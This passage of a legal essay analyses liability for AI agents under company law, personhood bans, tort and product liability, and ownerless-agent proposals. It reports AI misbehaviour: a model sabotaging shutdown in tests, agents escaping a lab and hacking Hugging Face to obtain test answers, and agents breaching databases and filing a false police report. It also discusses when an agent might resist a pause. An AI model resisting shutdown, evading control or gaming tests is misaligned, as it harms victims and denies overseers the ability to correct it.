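Article 14 of the preliminary draft lets a company carry out its ordinary operations without staff, but it doesn't by itself create a company without a human in charge. Muñoz's headline goes further, describing the reform as opening the door to companies "con IA y sin humanos" (with AI and without humans). A company still needs at least one member, who can be a human being or another company. Article 14 also neither abolishes the office of administrator nor opens it to software, and other articles presuppose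 that somebody holds it. The main types of company must publish the names of those on their administrative body, and administrators share liability for a company's debts if its purpose is criminal. Whether an AI agent could hold the office depends on the general rules for administrators.

Article 14 doesn't require any human to guarantee the company's debts. Members normally risk only what they have promised to contribute, and the article requires no minimum capital or insurance. If the chemical delivery business were an automated company with limited liability, the neighbour would collect $1.5 million and, ordinarily, nothing from the members. The neighbour couldn't argue for a further $9.5 million, because article 14 doesn't require anyone to add to the company's capital.

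The Argentine draft helps victims in two other ways. Article 14 makes the company responsible for damage its systems cause and does not mention fault, so a court might hold it liable even if it had taken every reasonable precaution. A court could also disregard the company's separate status if somebody used the company to frustrate other people's rights, and the victim would not have to prove an intention to defraud or harm. The neighbour could argue that somebody did this by putting a dangerous business into a company with almost no assets. But under the draft, judges must apply this remedy restrictively, so relying on it would be risky.

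A third provision makes members and administrators liable for a company's debts if the company has a lawful purpose but makes criminal business its main and continuing activity. Members who prove their good faith are exempt. If an agent told to maximise profit from online sales gradually came to make most of its money from fraud, a member who had never looked at the accounts would have to convince a court that they honestly had not known about the fraud.

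The two proposals also give officials very different roles. Delaware would admit firms one at a time, for a limited period, and could close them down. The Argentine draft creates a permanent option within ordinary company law and forbids registries from adding conditions. A company could state a very broad purpose, or state none and carry on any lawful activity. It could also have an electronic address instead of an office. These freedoms would apply to all companies and may be sensible for most, but they would give regulators fewer chances to notice an agent misbehaving.

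### State laws against AI personhood

Idaho, Utah and North Dakota have passed laws that deny personhood to AI. Idaho's one-sentence law, which took effect on 1 July 2022, provides that environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals and inanimate objects "shall not be granted personhood in the state of Idaho". Utah's law, which took effect on 1 May 2024, bars government bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood for artificial intelligence. The ban also covers bodies of water, land, plants, animals and the weather. In 2023 North Dakota excluded AI, animals and environmental elements from its general definition of a "person".

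These lists suggest that AI was not the main concern. The operative text of the Idaho and Utah laws contains no reasons, but the Utah sponsor, Representative Walt Brooks, was responding to proposals to give the Great Salt Lake legal rights, following the example of the Whanganui River. The legislators wanted to stop courts and local governments from creating new holders of rights, and they included AI in a list of possible ones. Their aim was reasonable, but it has little to do with whether an AI agent may manage a company.

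These laws therefore probably would not prevent a state from recognising an AIC. The legal person in the Delaware draft is a company, and all three states treat companies as persons. If an AIC from Delaware failed to pay a supplier in Boise, an Idaho court could give judgment against it without granting personhood to any software. The same is true of an Argentine automated company.

The Delaware draft defines "person" to include an AI agent wherever the word refers to an AIC's manager, binds the agent to the company's operating agreement, and presumes that it has knowledge and intentions. These rules are better read as describing only how the manager's conduct affects the company, because the agent gets no property, no claim of its own and no right to keep its job. A lawyer in Utah could still argue that a court applying the rules would be recognising legal personhood in AI.

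A ban in an ordinary statute mainly restrains judges, officials and local governments, since the legislature that passed it can later override it. Idaho's lawmakers, for example, could pass an AIC act next year, and it would override the 2022 ban where the two conflicted.

A state that wanted to keep AI agents from running companies would have to forbid that directly. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would deny AI systems personhood and also bar them from serving as an officer, director or manager of a company. But the law might not apply to an AIC formed in Delaware, since Delaware law would generally still govern its internal management. Ohio could try to address this by refusing to let AICs register to do business in the state.

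If a court refused to recognise an AIC at all, the member might lose more than the agent, because the liability shield depends on treating the AIC as separate from its owner. Without it, the neighbour with the burnt warehouse could argue that the agent was the member's tool and seek the whole $10 million from the member.

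## Would a separate status make anyone more accountable?

The neighbour with the burnt warehouse wants $10 million, but accountability usually also means giving someone a reason to prevent the next fire and finding out what caused this one. A rule can achieve one of these three aims without the others. If the state paid every victim from a public fund, for example, the owners of AI agents would have no more reason to be careful than before.

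### Paying the victim

Making an agent a legal person creates a new debtor without adding any money to pay its debts. Chesterman imagines a self-driving car that is its own legal person. The manufacturer could argue that the car should pay for an accident, but making the car pay would be "an empty formality" if it owned nothing. *Operational Agency* (2026) reports the same worry among critics of AI personhood, who point out that an AI may have no assets beyond what its creators gave it.

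Lawmakers would therefore have to require somebody to put money into the agent, and decide whether that money adds to what a victim can already collect or replaces it. Suppose the agent has a $1 million fund. If its owner remains liable, a victim who can sue a rich owner still collects $10 million, and a victim whose defendant has vanished gets $1 million instead of nothing. If the fund replaces the owner's liability, the victim who could have sued a rich owner loses $9 million. Delaware and Argentina would both normally let the fund replace the owner's liability.

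### The judgment-proof problem

Replacing the owner's liability also changes how careful she will be. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses people and firms that cannot pay for all the harm they might cause. Someone with $30,000 treats a $100,000 liability as a $30,000 one, because she can't lose more than she has. She may then take too little care, and may take up risky activities she would avoid if she had to pay for all the damage.

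Suppose a chemical delivery business run by an AI agent has a 1% chance each year of causing a $10 million fire. For $60,000 a year, the owner could have every load checked before it leaves, which would cut the chance to 0.2%. The checks would reduce the expected harm by $80,000 a year (0.8% of $10 million), so they are worth buying.

An owner who is liable for the whole $10 million will buy the $60,000 check, because it saves her $80,000 in expected damages. If a liability shield limits her loss to the $1 million she put into the business, the check saves her only 0.8% of that, or $8,000, so she won't buy it, even though the fire is just as likely and just as destructive.

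If she can lose an amount *A*, up to $10 million, the check is worth its price to her when

0.008 × *A* ≥ $60,000, that is, when *A* ≥ $7.5 million.

So the owner doesn't need to have the full $10 million at stake, but $1 million is far too little. Delaware's draft leaves the minimum capital for an AIC to the Secretary of State, so nobody can yet say whether a given business would have enough at stake.

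These figures assume strict liability, under which the owner pays for a fire however careful she was. Shavell shows that the problem is milder if she is liable only for negligence. An owner who buys the check then owes nothing after a fire, so she avoids the whole 1% risk of paying instead of just reducing it. With $1 million at stake, the check is worth $10,000 to her, still less than it costs, but she would buy it if she had $6 million in capital rather than $7.5 million. This assumes that a court can tell which precautions she should have taken, which may be hard with unfamiliar software.

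The shield also affects whether she runs the business at all. With the check, the business costs society $60,000 a year for the check plus $20,000 in expected fire damage, or $80,000 in total. An owner with $1 million at stake skips the check and expects to pay only $10,000 a year under strict liability. She will therefore run the business even if it earns just $15,000 a year, although it causes an average of $100,000 in damage. A separate status with a small fund can therefore make agents more numerous as well as less careful.

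Requiring $7.5 million in capital would fix the incentive but keep out some useful businesses. A start-up earning $200,000 a year would be worth having even if it never bought the check, since the damage it caused would average $100,000, but few start-ups have $7.5 million. For this reason, *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) concludes that the best capital requirement is always lower than the full harm. The paper models individuals with fixed wealth, but firms can sometimes raise more capital from investors, so the requirement may keep out fewer useful companies than the model implies. Compulsory insurance is another possible remedy, but it doesn't require a separate status for the agent.

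### Many entities, one model

So far the owner has had one business in one company. Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026) summarises a paper by Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank. Zucca treats AI personhood as a grant of separate assets and limited liability, and asks when it still leaves people with enough reason to be careful. One difficulty is that AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so an owner can split her activity among many of them.

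Suppose the delivery business has ten depots, each with a 0.1% chance a year of a $10 million fire. Checking the loads costs $6,000 per depot and cuts that chance to 0.02%. If one company with $10 million owns all ten depots, the check saves $8,000 per depot in expected damages, so the owner pays for it. She could instead put each depot in its own company with $1 million, which keeps the same $10 million in the business and meets a $1 million minimum for every company. But a fire can now cost her only $1 million, so the check saves her $800 per depot and she drops it. After a fire, the neighbour collects $1 million while the other nine companies keep their $9 million. John Walkovszky made the same complaint about a taxi fleet that was split among separate companies.

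Putting a few depots in each company barely helps. With two depots and $2 million in each of five companies, the check saves $1,600 per depot, still far less than it costs. Zucca similarly concludes that even entities of a few units preserve most of the liability shield. A regulator could restore the incentive by raising the minimum for each company, but it would have to demand $7.5 million from each of the ten, or $75 million in total from a business that was careful enough with $10 million as a single company.

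Supporters of AI-run companies doubt that owners would split their businesses like this. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that registering and funding each company costs money and that too many companies would get in each other's way. They note that AT&T hasn't created millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers. But the owner in the example gains from splitting her business into just ten companies. She saves $70,000 a year, because she stops paying for the check and her expected damages fall from $20,000 to $10,000. The nine extra companies would cost her $9,000 a year at the $1,000 annual tax in Delaware's draft.

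Zucca's other main concern is that many AI entities run on the same model. Suppose 500 unrelated owners each have a delivery business with $1 million in capital and a 1% yearly chance of a $10 million fire. If the fires are independent, about five happen in a typical year and cause $50 million in damage. The owners could pool the risk by each paying $100,000 a year into a common fund. But suppose all 500 businesses use a model with the same defect, which has a 1% chance each year of causing a fire at every one of them. The damage still averages $50 million a year, but there is none in most years and $5 billion in a year when the defect causes fires. The fund would probably run out that year, and the businesses' own capital would cover only $500 million.

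None of the 500 owners can repair the model, so the developer's incentive matters most. If the developer could spend $20 million a year on tests that cut the chance of the defect from 1% to 0.2%, the tests would prevent $40 million in expected damage. But if it had to pay only 5% of the damage, the tests would save it only $2 million, so it wouldn't run them. It would have to bear at least half the damage to recover the cost of these tests. Further tests that cost $7.6 million a year and prevented $8 million of the remaining $10 million in expected damage would also be worthwhile, but the developer would run them only if it bore at least 95% of the damage.

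According to Zucca, developers currently bear only a small fraction of the harm that defects in their models cause, when efficient care would require them to bear nearly all of the loss that the firms using the models can't pay. If nobody can observe a developer's safety work, the developer should bear the full harm. Zucca compares the arrangement to a securitisation, in which a lender bundles loans and sells investors claims on the repayments. Securitisation rules require at least 5% of the risk to be kept back rather than passed to investors. Those rules serve a different purpose, but 5% is far below the share Zucca thinks AI developers would need to bear. Investors can also demand a lower price if the loans look risky, while the neighbours of a chemical depot carry most of the risk of the developer's mistakes and have no price to negotiate.

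Capital rules may not solve this either. Insurance regulators use a standard that requires a firm to hold enough capital to have a 99.5% chance of surviving the year. If a shared defect has a 0.4% chance of causing $5 billion in damage that year, and the firm faces no other serious risk, it can meet the standard without holding any capital for the defect. The firm then has little to lose if the disaster happens, so it has little reason to make it less likely. Zucca warns that such rules can leave the prevention of rare, shared failures "almost entirely unrewarded".

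Zucca still thinks limited liability for AI entities could leave people with enough reason to be careful, on these conditions:

- Courts add together the debts of all the entities that one owner controls.
- A developer pays for the damage that flaws in its model cause, and keeps enough money in reserve to do so.
- Regulators ask whether a capital rule gives firms a reason to prevent harm, and not only whether it keeps them solvent.

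In the example, the first condition would let the neighbour collect from all ten companies, so the owner would again save $80,000 by checking the loads. The second would give the model's developer a reason to run the tests.

Ordinary companies can also split themselves up, and a defective model would do the same damage if the agents using it had no legal status. But AI makes splitting cheaper. Ten companies used to need somebody to run them, which limited how finely an owner could divide a business. Zucca's conditions would reduce the danger by making owners and developers pay more, without relying on the agent being able to answer for its own actions.

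### Can anyone deter the agent itself?

Arbel and colleagues also want the law to influence the agent directly. An owner uses an agent so that she doesn't have to make every decision, and if she had to watch them all she might as well do the work herself. They compare suing only the owner to a legal system in which Wal-Mart could be liable for an employee's murderous rampage but the employee never could. The employee knows his own plans and can prevent the killings by not committing them.

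One proposal is an "A-corp", a company that humans own and AI agents run. An agent needs money and computing power to pursue any goal. If the A-corp holds these resources, a court can take some of them after the agent causes harm, and an agent that can plan ahead will try to avoid that loss. *AI Rights for Human Safety* uses game theory to make a related case for giving AIs the basic private-law rights that companies have. It argues that under current law humans and AIs would each do best by disabling or destroying the other.

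The deterrent has the same limit for the agent as for its owner, though. If the delivery agent's goal is to make its A-corp as rich as possible and the A-corp has $1 million, checking the loads still saves $8,000 and costs $60,000. A rational agent will skip the check, however intelligent it is. The agent might lose more than the $1 million if the A-corp failed, because an A-corp with no money can't pay for computing power and its agents would have to stop. But the chance to continue would have to be worth another $6.5 million to the agent to justify the check.

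A good reputation could provide some of that extra value. Wulf Kaal, a law professor in Minnesota, sets aside whether agents should have rights and asks what an agent has to lose. He argues, in an article summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Kaal on Legal Rights for Intelligent Agents* (2026), that an agent with a reputation record may avoid misconduct to keep it. Suppose an agent that sells furniture online has years of good reviews, which will bring it $100,000 in future profit. It could cheat a customer out of $20,000, with a 30% chance that the marketplace would find out and delete the reviews. Cheating would cost it an average of $30,000 in future profit, which is more than the $20,000 it would gain, so it stays honest.

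Kaal applies the same reasoning to switching an agent off. If the marketplace pauses the furniture seller for a week to inspect it, and the agent keeps its reviews and whatever it needs to start again, accepting the pause may suit it better than moving itself to another server. It would lose a week's sales, but if it resisted and somebody caught it, it would lose its reviews. This works only if enough of what the agent wants can wait. An agent whose only goal is to sell a set of garden chairs by Friday gains nothing from keeping good reviews after that. The incentive also weakens, and may reverse, if the pause could last indefinitely, because the agent can't benefit from a reputation it never uses again.

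The record also has to be safe from wrongful destruction. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a rival's false complaints will get the furniture seller's reviews deleted even if it deals honestly. Cheating then costs it only $15,000 on average, because half the time it would have lost the reviews anyway, so it takes the $20,000. Kaal concludes that it matters who can stop an agent's record from being wrongfully destroyed. That gives some reason to protect the record, but the owner or the marketplace could do so without the agent having any rights of its own.

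Critics object that nobody can punish a system that its owner can copy or reset. If a court fines an agent and the owner then wipes its memory, the agent learns nothing from the fine. But a penalty can still deter an agent that expects it, even if the agent won't remember it afterwards. The objection is stronger if punishment is supposed to make a wrongdoer suffer or feel remorse, because then deleting the record of an agent that feels nothing isn't really punishment.

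The problem of copying is harder to answer. Arbel and colleagues imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, who are happy as long as either of them gets what she wants. Punishing Anna for Betty's crime would deter neither of them, and Anna might even confess to protect her sister. An agent might regard its copies this way. The article cites tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. When the researchers told models that no other copy existed and that they would never run again once shut down, those that already resisted shutdown did so more often. The effect was fairly small, but it suggests that some models may care less about being shut down if a copy survives.

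Arbel and colleagues reply that a copy without resources can't do much. They compare model weights stored in a folder to DNA in a test tube. The new copy would have no money unless the original gave it some, and the original would then have less. A copy of the furniture seller would also start with no reviews if the marketplace keeps the record of them. So a court that wants to deter an agent should take away things its copies can't bring with them. The penalty will still be weak if new sellers can earn customers' trust in a week, or if the agent has hidden money where the court can't reach it.

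There is little evidence yet on how agents respond to actual legal penalties. Arbel and colleagues have put a simulation online in which language models change their choices as the expected legal consequences change. Outside a simulation, an agent would also have to find out about the rule, judge its chance of getting caught and have a goal that the penalty would damage, all of which its owner partly controls.

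### Compared with what?

The best argument for a registered entity is that victims might otherwise have nobody to sue. This argument doesn't depend on deterring the agent. Arbel and colleagues imagine a homeowner in 2030 who lets an AI assistant speed up the internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and consults models from other companies. Three months later the FBI comes to the door because the house has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. Some of the agents involved no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the one that approved the connection.

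An A-corp would have a public entry naming its human owner, and each of its actions would need a digital certificate. If an agent bought a service for the A-corp, investigators could trace its permission to the agent that granted it, and then to the owner. This would help most with contracts, because a supplier could refuse to deal with an agent that had no certificate. It would help less with a break-in, since an agent can guess a password without showing anyone a certificate. The record comes from the rule requiring it, which lawmakers could also impose on agents without separate status.

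Still, an entity with $1 million and a good record may be better for victims than an anonymous program. Suppose the owner of an unregistered delivery agent is rich, but victims have only a 10% chance of tracing her. If her agent starts a $10 million fire, the neighbour collects $1 million on average. Checking the loads saves the owner 10% of $80,000, or $8,000. Both figures are the same as for an owner who is easy to find but can lose only $1 million, so being hard to trace weakens her incentive to be careful as much as being judgment-proof would. The registered entity pays victims more on average and gives its owner a stronger reason to be careful if the chance of tracing the unregistered agent's owner is below 10%, but it does worse on both if the chance is higher.

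Supporters of a separate status compare a registered entity with an agent that nobody can trace, while critics compare it with an owner who is easy to find and can pay in full. Gervais and Nay (2026) make the critics' comparison in *The Phantom Agent*, arguing that the law can achieve the practical aims of AI personhood by attributing an agent's conduct to the humans behind it. Their argument holds for the retailer with a dishonest purchasing agent, but not when nobody can find those humans.

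The right comparison depends on who would register. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability partly because it would encourage owners to use A-corps, but it would attract the owners who are already easy to trace. An owner whom anyone could trace would cut her exposure from $10 million to $1 million by registering. An unregistered owner with a 1% chance of being traced expects to pay only $100,000 after a fire, so she would stay away because registering would cost her more. Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary registration won't be enough and consider making it compulsory, but then limited liability would no longer be needed as an inducement.

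Their other reason for the shield is that making an owner pay for harm she could not practicably have prevented doesn't deter anything. Liability for such harm won't improve her supervision on the day, but if she expects to pay for accidents, she will choose more carefully which agent to buy, what work to give it and whether to use one at all. Arbel and colleagues say they are "not dogmatists" about limited liability and would accept more liability for owners if experience showed a need for it. A compulsory register could record the owner's name and keep the agent's log while leaving her liable for the whole $10 million.

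## How can the law reach the people behind an agent, and what if there are none?

Leaving the owner liable for the whole $10 million helps the neighbour only if some rule makes the owner liable in the first place, and owners aren't normally liable for all the damage their property does. Critics of AI personhood reply that existing law already has several such rules. The critics are mostly right when someone can find the owner, although each rule has gaps.

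### Routes to the owner and the developer

Suppose the owner of the chemical delivery business runs it in her own name, with no company to shield her. The neighbour could compare her to an employer, who has to pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, however carefully the employer chose and supervised them. Gervais and Nay would apply this rule, called *respondeat superior*, to AI agents. Some claims, such as fraud, also require intent. Gervais and Nay argue that courts could attribute an agent's apparent intent to its principal, because courts already infer intent from conduct and impute it from one person to another.

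An employer's liability normally depends on an employee having done wrong, and software that isn't a person can't commit a legal wrong. A court could avoid this problem by asking whether a human dispatcher who sent the same two chemicals to the same depot would have been careless. An employer is also liable only for wrongs connected to the job. If a human dispatcher burned down the warehouse because of a private feud, his employer would probably not have to pay. An owner might try the same argument about an agent that went far beyond its instructions, but an agent has no private life and does everything while running for its owner.

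In a negligence claim, the neighbour would argue that the owner was careless, for example because she didn't pay to have the loads checked. Courts weigh the cost of a precaution against the likelihood and seriousness of the harm, and $60,000 a year was worth spending to prevent $80,000 of expected damage. But the neighbour has to prove what the owner failed to do, and the owner keeps most of the records. Some firms don't know which agents they are running. Blycha and colleagues believe that staff in most organisations now use agents without approval, often without the directors' knowledge. They argue that this doesn't excuse the directors, who have a duty to find out what is happening in their company.

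Under strict liability, the neighbour would not have to prove carelessness. Someone who keeps a tiger has to pay for the injuries it causes, even if she built a good cage. Blycha and colleagues leave open whether the law should treat people who deploy AI agents the same way. They worry that firms would stop using agents if they had no practical way to manage or insure the risk. That might be the right result for an agent that moves dangerous chemicals, but strict liability would be hard to justify for one that books restaurants. Both agents might operate equally independently, so the rule would have to depend on the kind of work an agent does.

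Product liability reaches the developer. The EU's new product liability directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, expressly treats software as a product and covers products that reach the market after that date. A manufacturer has to compensate people harmed by a defective product even if it took every care. Blycha and colleagues point to article 7(2), under which courts consider a product's reasonably foreseeable use and its ability to keep learning after release when deciding whether it is defective. A developer therefore can't count on escaping liability because an agent learned dangerous behaviour after the sale. The court has to presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively hard to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely.

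The neighbour would still get nothing under the directive. Only human beings can claim, and they can't claim for property used exclusively for business, such as a commercial warehouse. Purely financial losses don't count either, so Luna's candle maker couldn't use the directive to collect an unpaid bill. The directive would help somebody hospitalised by the chemical fumes. But it doesn't apply to free open-source software that nobody supplies commercially, and an agent without an owner might well be running on such software. A companion proposal would have made it easier to prove negligence claims over AI, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025.

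Plaintiffs in the United States have brought a growing number of product liability claims over chatbots. To show that a design was defective, they often have to identify a feasible alternative design. According to the National Law Review, developers may reply that nobody can trace a particular output to a particular piece of programming, so there is nothing specific to redesign.

More than one party may be at fault. *Acting with AI* (2026) criticises the habit of looking for a single culprit, either the user who gave the instruction or the company that built the system, when courts have long divided liability among several defendants. Suppose a court finds the owner 30% responsible for the fire, the developer 50%, and a contractor who connected the agent to the depot's booking system 20%, but the contractor has gone bankrupt. If each defendant owes only its own share, the neighbour collects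 $8 million. If they are jointly and severally liable, the neighbour can collect the full $10 million from the owner or the developer, as long as one of them can pay, and those two absorb the contractor's share.

### Can a defendant blame the machine?

In California, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system may not answer any of these claims by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The rule is section 1714.46 of the state's civil code, which FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* reproduces. It began as a bill called AB 316, and the Assembly approved the final version by 78 votes to none in September 2025, as LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025) records.

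The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) mentions Air Canada's attempt to blame its chatbot but found no example of a defendant who had succeeded with this argument. The technology industry group TechNet and the state's Chamber of Commerce worried that judges might read the bill as excluding all evidence about an AI system's behaviour. Amendments of 2 September 2025, described in the California Legislature's *AB 316*, clarified which defences and evidence remained available. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and blame another "person or entity".

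AB 316 therefore doesn't make anyone liable. The neighbour would still have to prove every element of the claim. The owner could no longer argue that the agent acted on its own, but she could argue that she couldn't have foreseen what it would do, and a well-advised defendant will. Still, the statute has a practical advantage over the proposals that attach a status to independent operation, because it applies at any level of autonomy and nobody has to measure how autonomous an AI system is.

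A separate status in another state could weaken the ban. If a Delaware AIC had used the developer's model, the developer could argue that the AIC was the "entity" at fault. A court might then assign part of the blame to a company with only $1 million.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI will test how far the law can reach a developer. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in San Francisco on 16 November, blames the company's decisions and dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", alleging that OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without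 proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how closely it controlled its tests, and that the company has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times.

The state relies on its statute against unfair business practices and on the law of public nuisance, which covers interference with rights a community shares. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit seemed to single the company out over a problem every major AI lab had identified. He also said that OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. In that reply, he didn't suggest that anyone other than OpenAI should answer for the agents. AB 316 may not matter much to the case, since the dispute will probably be about what OpenAI should have foreseen.

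The suit is mainly about changing OpenAI's behaviour. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state wants court orders against the alleged practices, the return of money OpenAI obtained improperly, any profits from the violations, and a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. They could be far higher if the court counted every customer misled by a safety promise. Either way, the penalties would go to public funds, and Hugging Face would probably need its own lawsuit to recover what the break-in cost it.

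### Independent conduct as evidence

California is using the agents' behaviour as evidence about OpenAI. *Operational Agency*, an article by Anirban Mukherjee and Hannah Chang, develops this kind of reasoning into a general method. It rejects legal personhood for AI but still takes account of what an agent does on its own. A court would look at how the agent pursued its goal to judge what people intended, at what it could predict to judge what they could foresee, and at its safety features to judge how much care they took. The court would then work out how the developer, the firm that adapted the model, the firm that deployed it and the user each contributed to the harm, and divide the blame accordingly.

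Mukherjee and Chang begin with an agent called CreatorBot. A user asks it for a report on market trends, and it creates a team of "ScraperBots" that copy huge amounts of copyrighted material. Nobody can sue the bots. The user gave an innocent instruction, didn't know about the copying and had no practical way to supervise it. The developer can point out that its software has many lawful uses. Each of the usual copyright claims may therefore fail, even though people built, released and used the system that did the copying.

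A biased hiring algorithm is one of the article's five case studies, and a simple version shows how the method would work. Suppose a retailer buys a hiring agent and tells it to shortlist applicants who will stay for at least two years. The agent finds that people with gaps in their careers tend to leave sooner, and starts to reject them. Although nobody at the retailer told it to prefer men, it shortlists 60 of the 200 men who apply and only 30 of the 200 women, because more of the women have taken time off to raise children.

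The agent's logs show that it was trying to predict length of service, as instructed, so they are poor evidence that the retailer meant to exclude women. They would be much better evidence if a manager had told it to avoid applicants who might take parental leave. If the agent had also estimated the make-up of each shortlist in advance and displayed it on a screen the manager used every day, the retailer could have foreseen the result. If the vendor had given customers no way to see that estimate, the vendor would be more to blame. A court would probably put most of the blame on the retailer if the vendor had included a test comparing results for men and women and the retailer had switched it off because it slowed down hiring.

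No human chose to penalise career gaps, so in that sense the agent made the choice itself. Mukherjee and Chang would use that choice to find out what the retailer and the vendor did wrong, without making the agent a defendant. In this example, a claimant might not need the method to reach the retailer. Under American employment law, an employer can be liable for a hiring practice that excludes many more women than men without a good business reason, even if the employer meant no harm. The method would help more with a claim against the vendor or one that required proof of intent.

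Mukherjee and Chang's argument is weakest where it infers human intentions from an agent's goals. They justify the inference by saying that developers train AI systems with rewards that reflect how people make decisions. The inference is plausible for the hiring agent, which pursued the goal it was given. But Hugging Face concluded that OpenAI's agents had broken in to get the answers to a cybersecurity test, and it is hard to believe anybody at OpenAI wanted them to. An agent's goal in such a case may be good evidence of careless training or testing, but a court can infer little from it about what the company intended.

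### The Roman business fund

Mukherjee and Chang compare their approach to the Roman *peculium*, the fund with which an enslaved person could run a business for an owner. Suppose an enslaved man used a fund of 1,000 sesterces to run a bakery and bought 3,000 sesterces' worth of grain on credit. If his owner had ordered the purchase, the seller could sue the owner for the whole 3,000. If the baker had bought it on his own initiative as part of managing the fund, the owner was liable only up to the fund's value, 1,000. If the baker committed a wrong such as theft, the owner could either pay damages or hand him over to the victim.

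The *peculium* shows that a business can have its own fund even if whoever runs it is not a legal person. But the Roman limit on liability is a bad model for AI agents, because it reduced what owners owed if they stayed uninvolved. The baker's owner owed 3,000 sesterces if he gave the order but only 1,000 if he left the decision to the baker.

Handing over an agent wouldn't help the neighbour much either, because a creditor can rarely sell it. The comparison covers only these rules about money, because slavery also wronged the baker himself.

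### What if nobody is behind the agent?

AI agents have already acted out of control. On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits sued five AI companies in San Francisco. Their filing, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), describes agents that tried to hack a university's digital library, got into an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. But the news reports it cites trace these incidents to OpenAI or Anthropic, companies that plaintiffs can find and sue.

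No well-documented case seems to exist yet of an AI agent that harmed somebody and had no owner at all. The agent that Leibo and colleagues describe, which pays for its own servers and outlives its owner, is imaginary. Simpler software has come close to being ownerless. Tornado Cash, a service for hiding where cryptocurrency came from, relies partly on blockchain programs that even its developers can't alter or stop. In 2024 a US appeals court led that the government couldn't block those programs as somebody's property, because nobody could own or control them. An AI agent also needs computing power, which somebody can usually cut off. But Blycha and colleagues cite research that Anthropic published in October 2026, suggesting that AI models may be able to copy themselves without access to a data centre.

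People call an agent "ownerless" in several situations, and existing law deals with some of them. If the owner dies, her property, including her accounts, her cryptocurrency and any rights she had in the agent, normally passes to her heirs, or usually to the state if she has none. The neighbour can claim against her estate for a fire that happened while she was alive. Her heirs might also be liable for later fires if they knew about the agent and let it carry on, but they may never discover that it exists.

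If the owner is alive but hiding, investigators have to trace her, perhaps through her payments for computing power. If she is known but has no money, the neighbour is no worse off than other victims of an insolvent defendant. An agent has no principal only if it runs on money and computers that nobody has a claim to, or if everyone with a claim has disappeared.

In that last case the neighbour would have nobody to sue. Alexander and colleagues explain that when an object causes harm, the law either traces responsibility to a legal subject or treats the event as an "act of god". The neighbour would have to rely on fire insurance, as after a lightning strike.

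### Collars for dogs and companies for wolves

The most direct proposal for such agents appeared in December 2026. Legal Theory Blog's *Boddy et al. on a Charter of the AI Forest* (2026) summarises an article by Seán Boddy of Harvard Law School and colleagues. They classify AI agents as medieval English law classified dogs and wolves, by danger and by how closely they are tied to an owner. They compare a harmless agent with an owner to a Pomeranian, and a dangerous one with no owner to a wolf.

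An agent with an owner would wear a "digital collar", identification showing what it could do and who was responsible for it. An agent with no identifiable principal could incorporate, which would give it its own identity. To use the open network, an incorporated agent would also need assets or insurance to pay for harm. Boddy and colleagues believe that ownerless agents might register voluntarily if they couldn't use the network otherwise, and call this "self-domestication".

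An insurance requirement could separate acceptable agents from dangerous ones. Suppose an ownerless delivery agent earns $60,000 a year and has a 1% yearly chance of causing a $10 million fire. An insurer would expect to pay an average of $100,000 a year in claims and would charge more than that, so the agent couldn't afford to register. If the chance were 0.1%, the premium might be a little over $10,000, which the agent could afford. The more dangerous agent would lose its access to the network, which is the right result if someone can enforce the exclusion.

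That is the plan's weakest point. The internet has no single point of entry, and an agent may be able to pass as a human user. Boone reports that OpenAI's agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to get into Hugging Face's servers, and a register would not have stopped them. Refusing service to unregistered agents would work best against those that do ordinary business. An agent that supported itself by theft would have less need to register, so the agents that incorporated would probably be the least worrying ones.

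A person could also abandon an agent on purpose. She might launch the delivery agent anonymously, let it incorporate as ownerless and arrange for its profits to reach her through a third party. After a fire, the neighbour could claim on the agent's insurance but not against her. Lawmakers could keep anyone who releases an agent liable for it, so that incorporation helps victims without giving owners a reason to disappear. Any time limit on that liability would have to give investigators long enough to find the person.

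Legal personhood is easier to justify for a true orphan than for the agents in Delaware's draft, because an orphan has no owner for the status to protect. It would also be convenient, since insurance policies and bank accounts need holders. But a human trustee could hold both instead and, unlike the agent, could have a duty to switch the agent off.

If an agent has an owner, the law needs only identification, which doesn't require making the agent a legal person. Arbel and colleagues call identification "thin" if it ties an AI's actions to a human being, and "thick" if it also distinguishes one agent from another over time. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026) compares the task to the problem that corporations solved when businesses had grown too sprawling for courts to name a responsible party. Thin identification is closer to a car's number plate.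 In Blycha and colleagues' registry, each agent is a legal object tied to one or more identified legal persons, and revoking its registration removes its authority to act.

An entry in Blycha's registry would not give an agent a legal identity in the international law sense, though some people would call it that. Alexander and colleagues use the term for recognition as a natural person, which for human beings usually begins with the registration of a birth. In most countries this recognition brings basic rights, such as the right to life and freedom from slavery. The registry entry would give an agent none of these rights.

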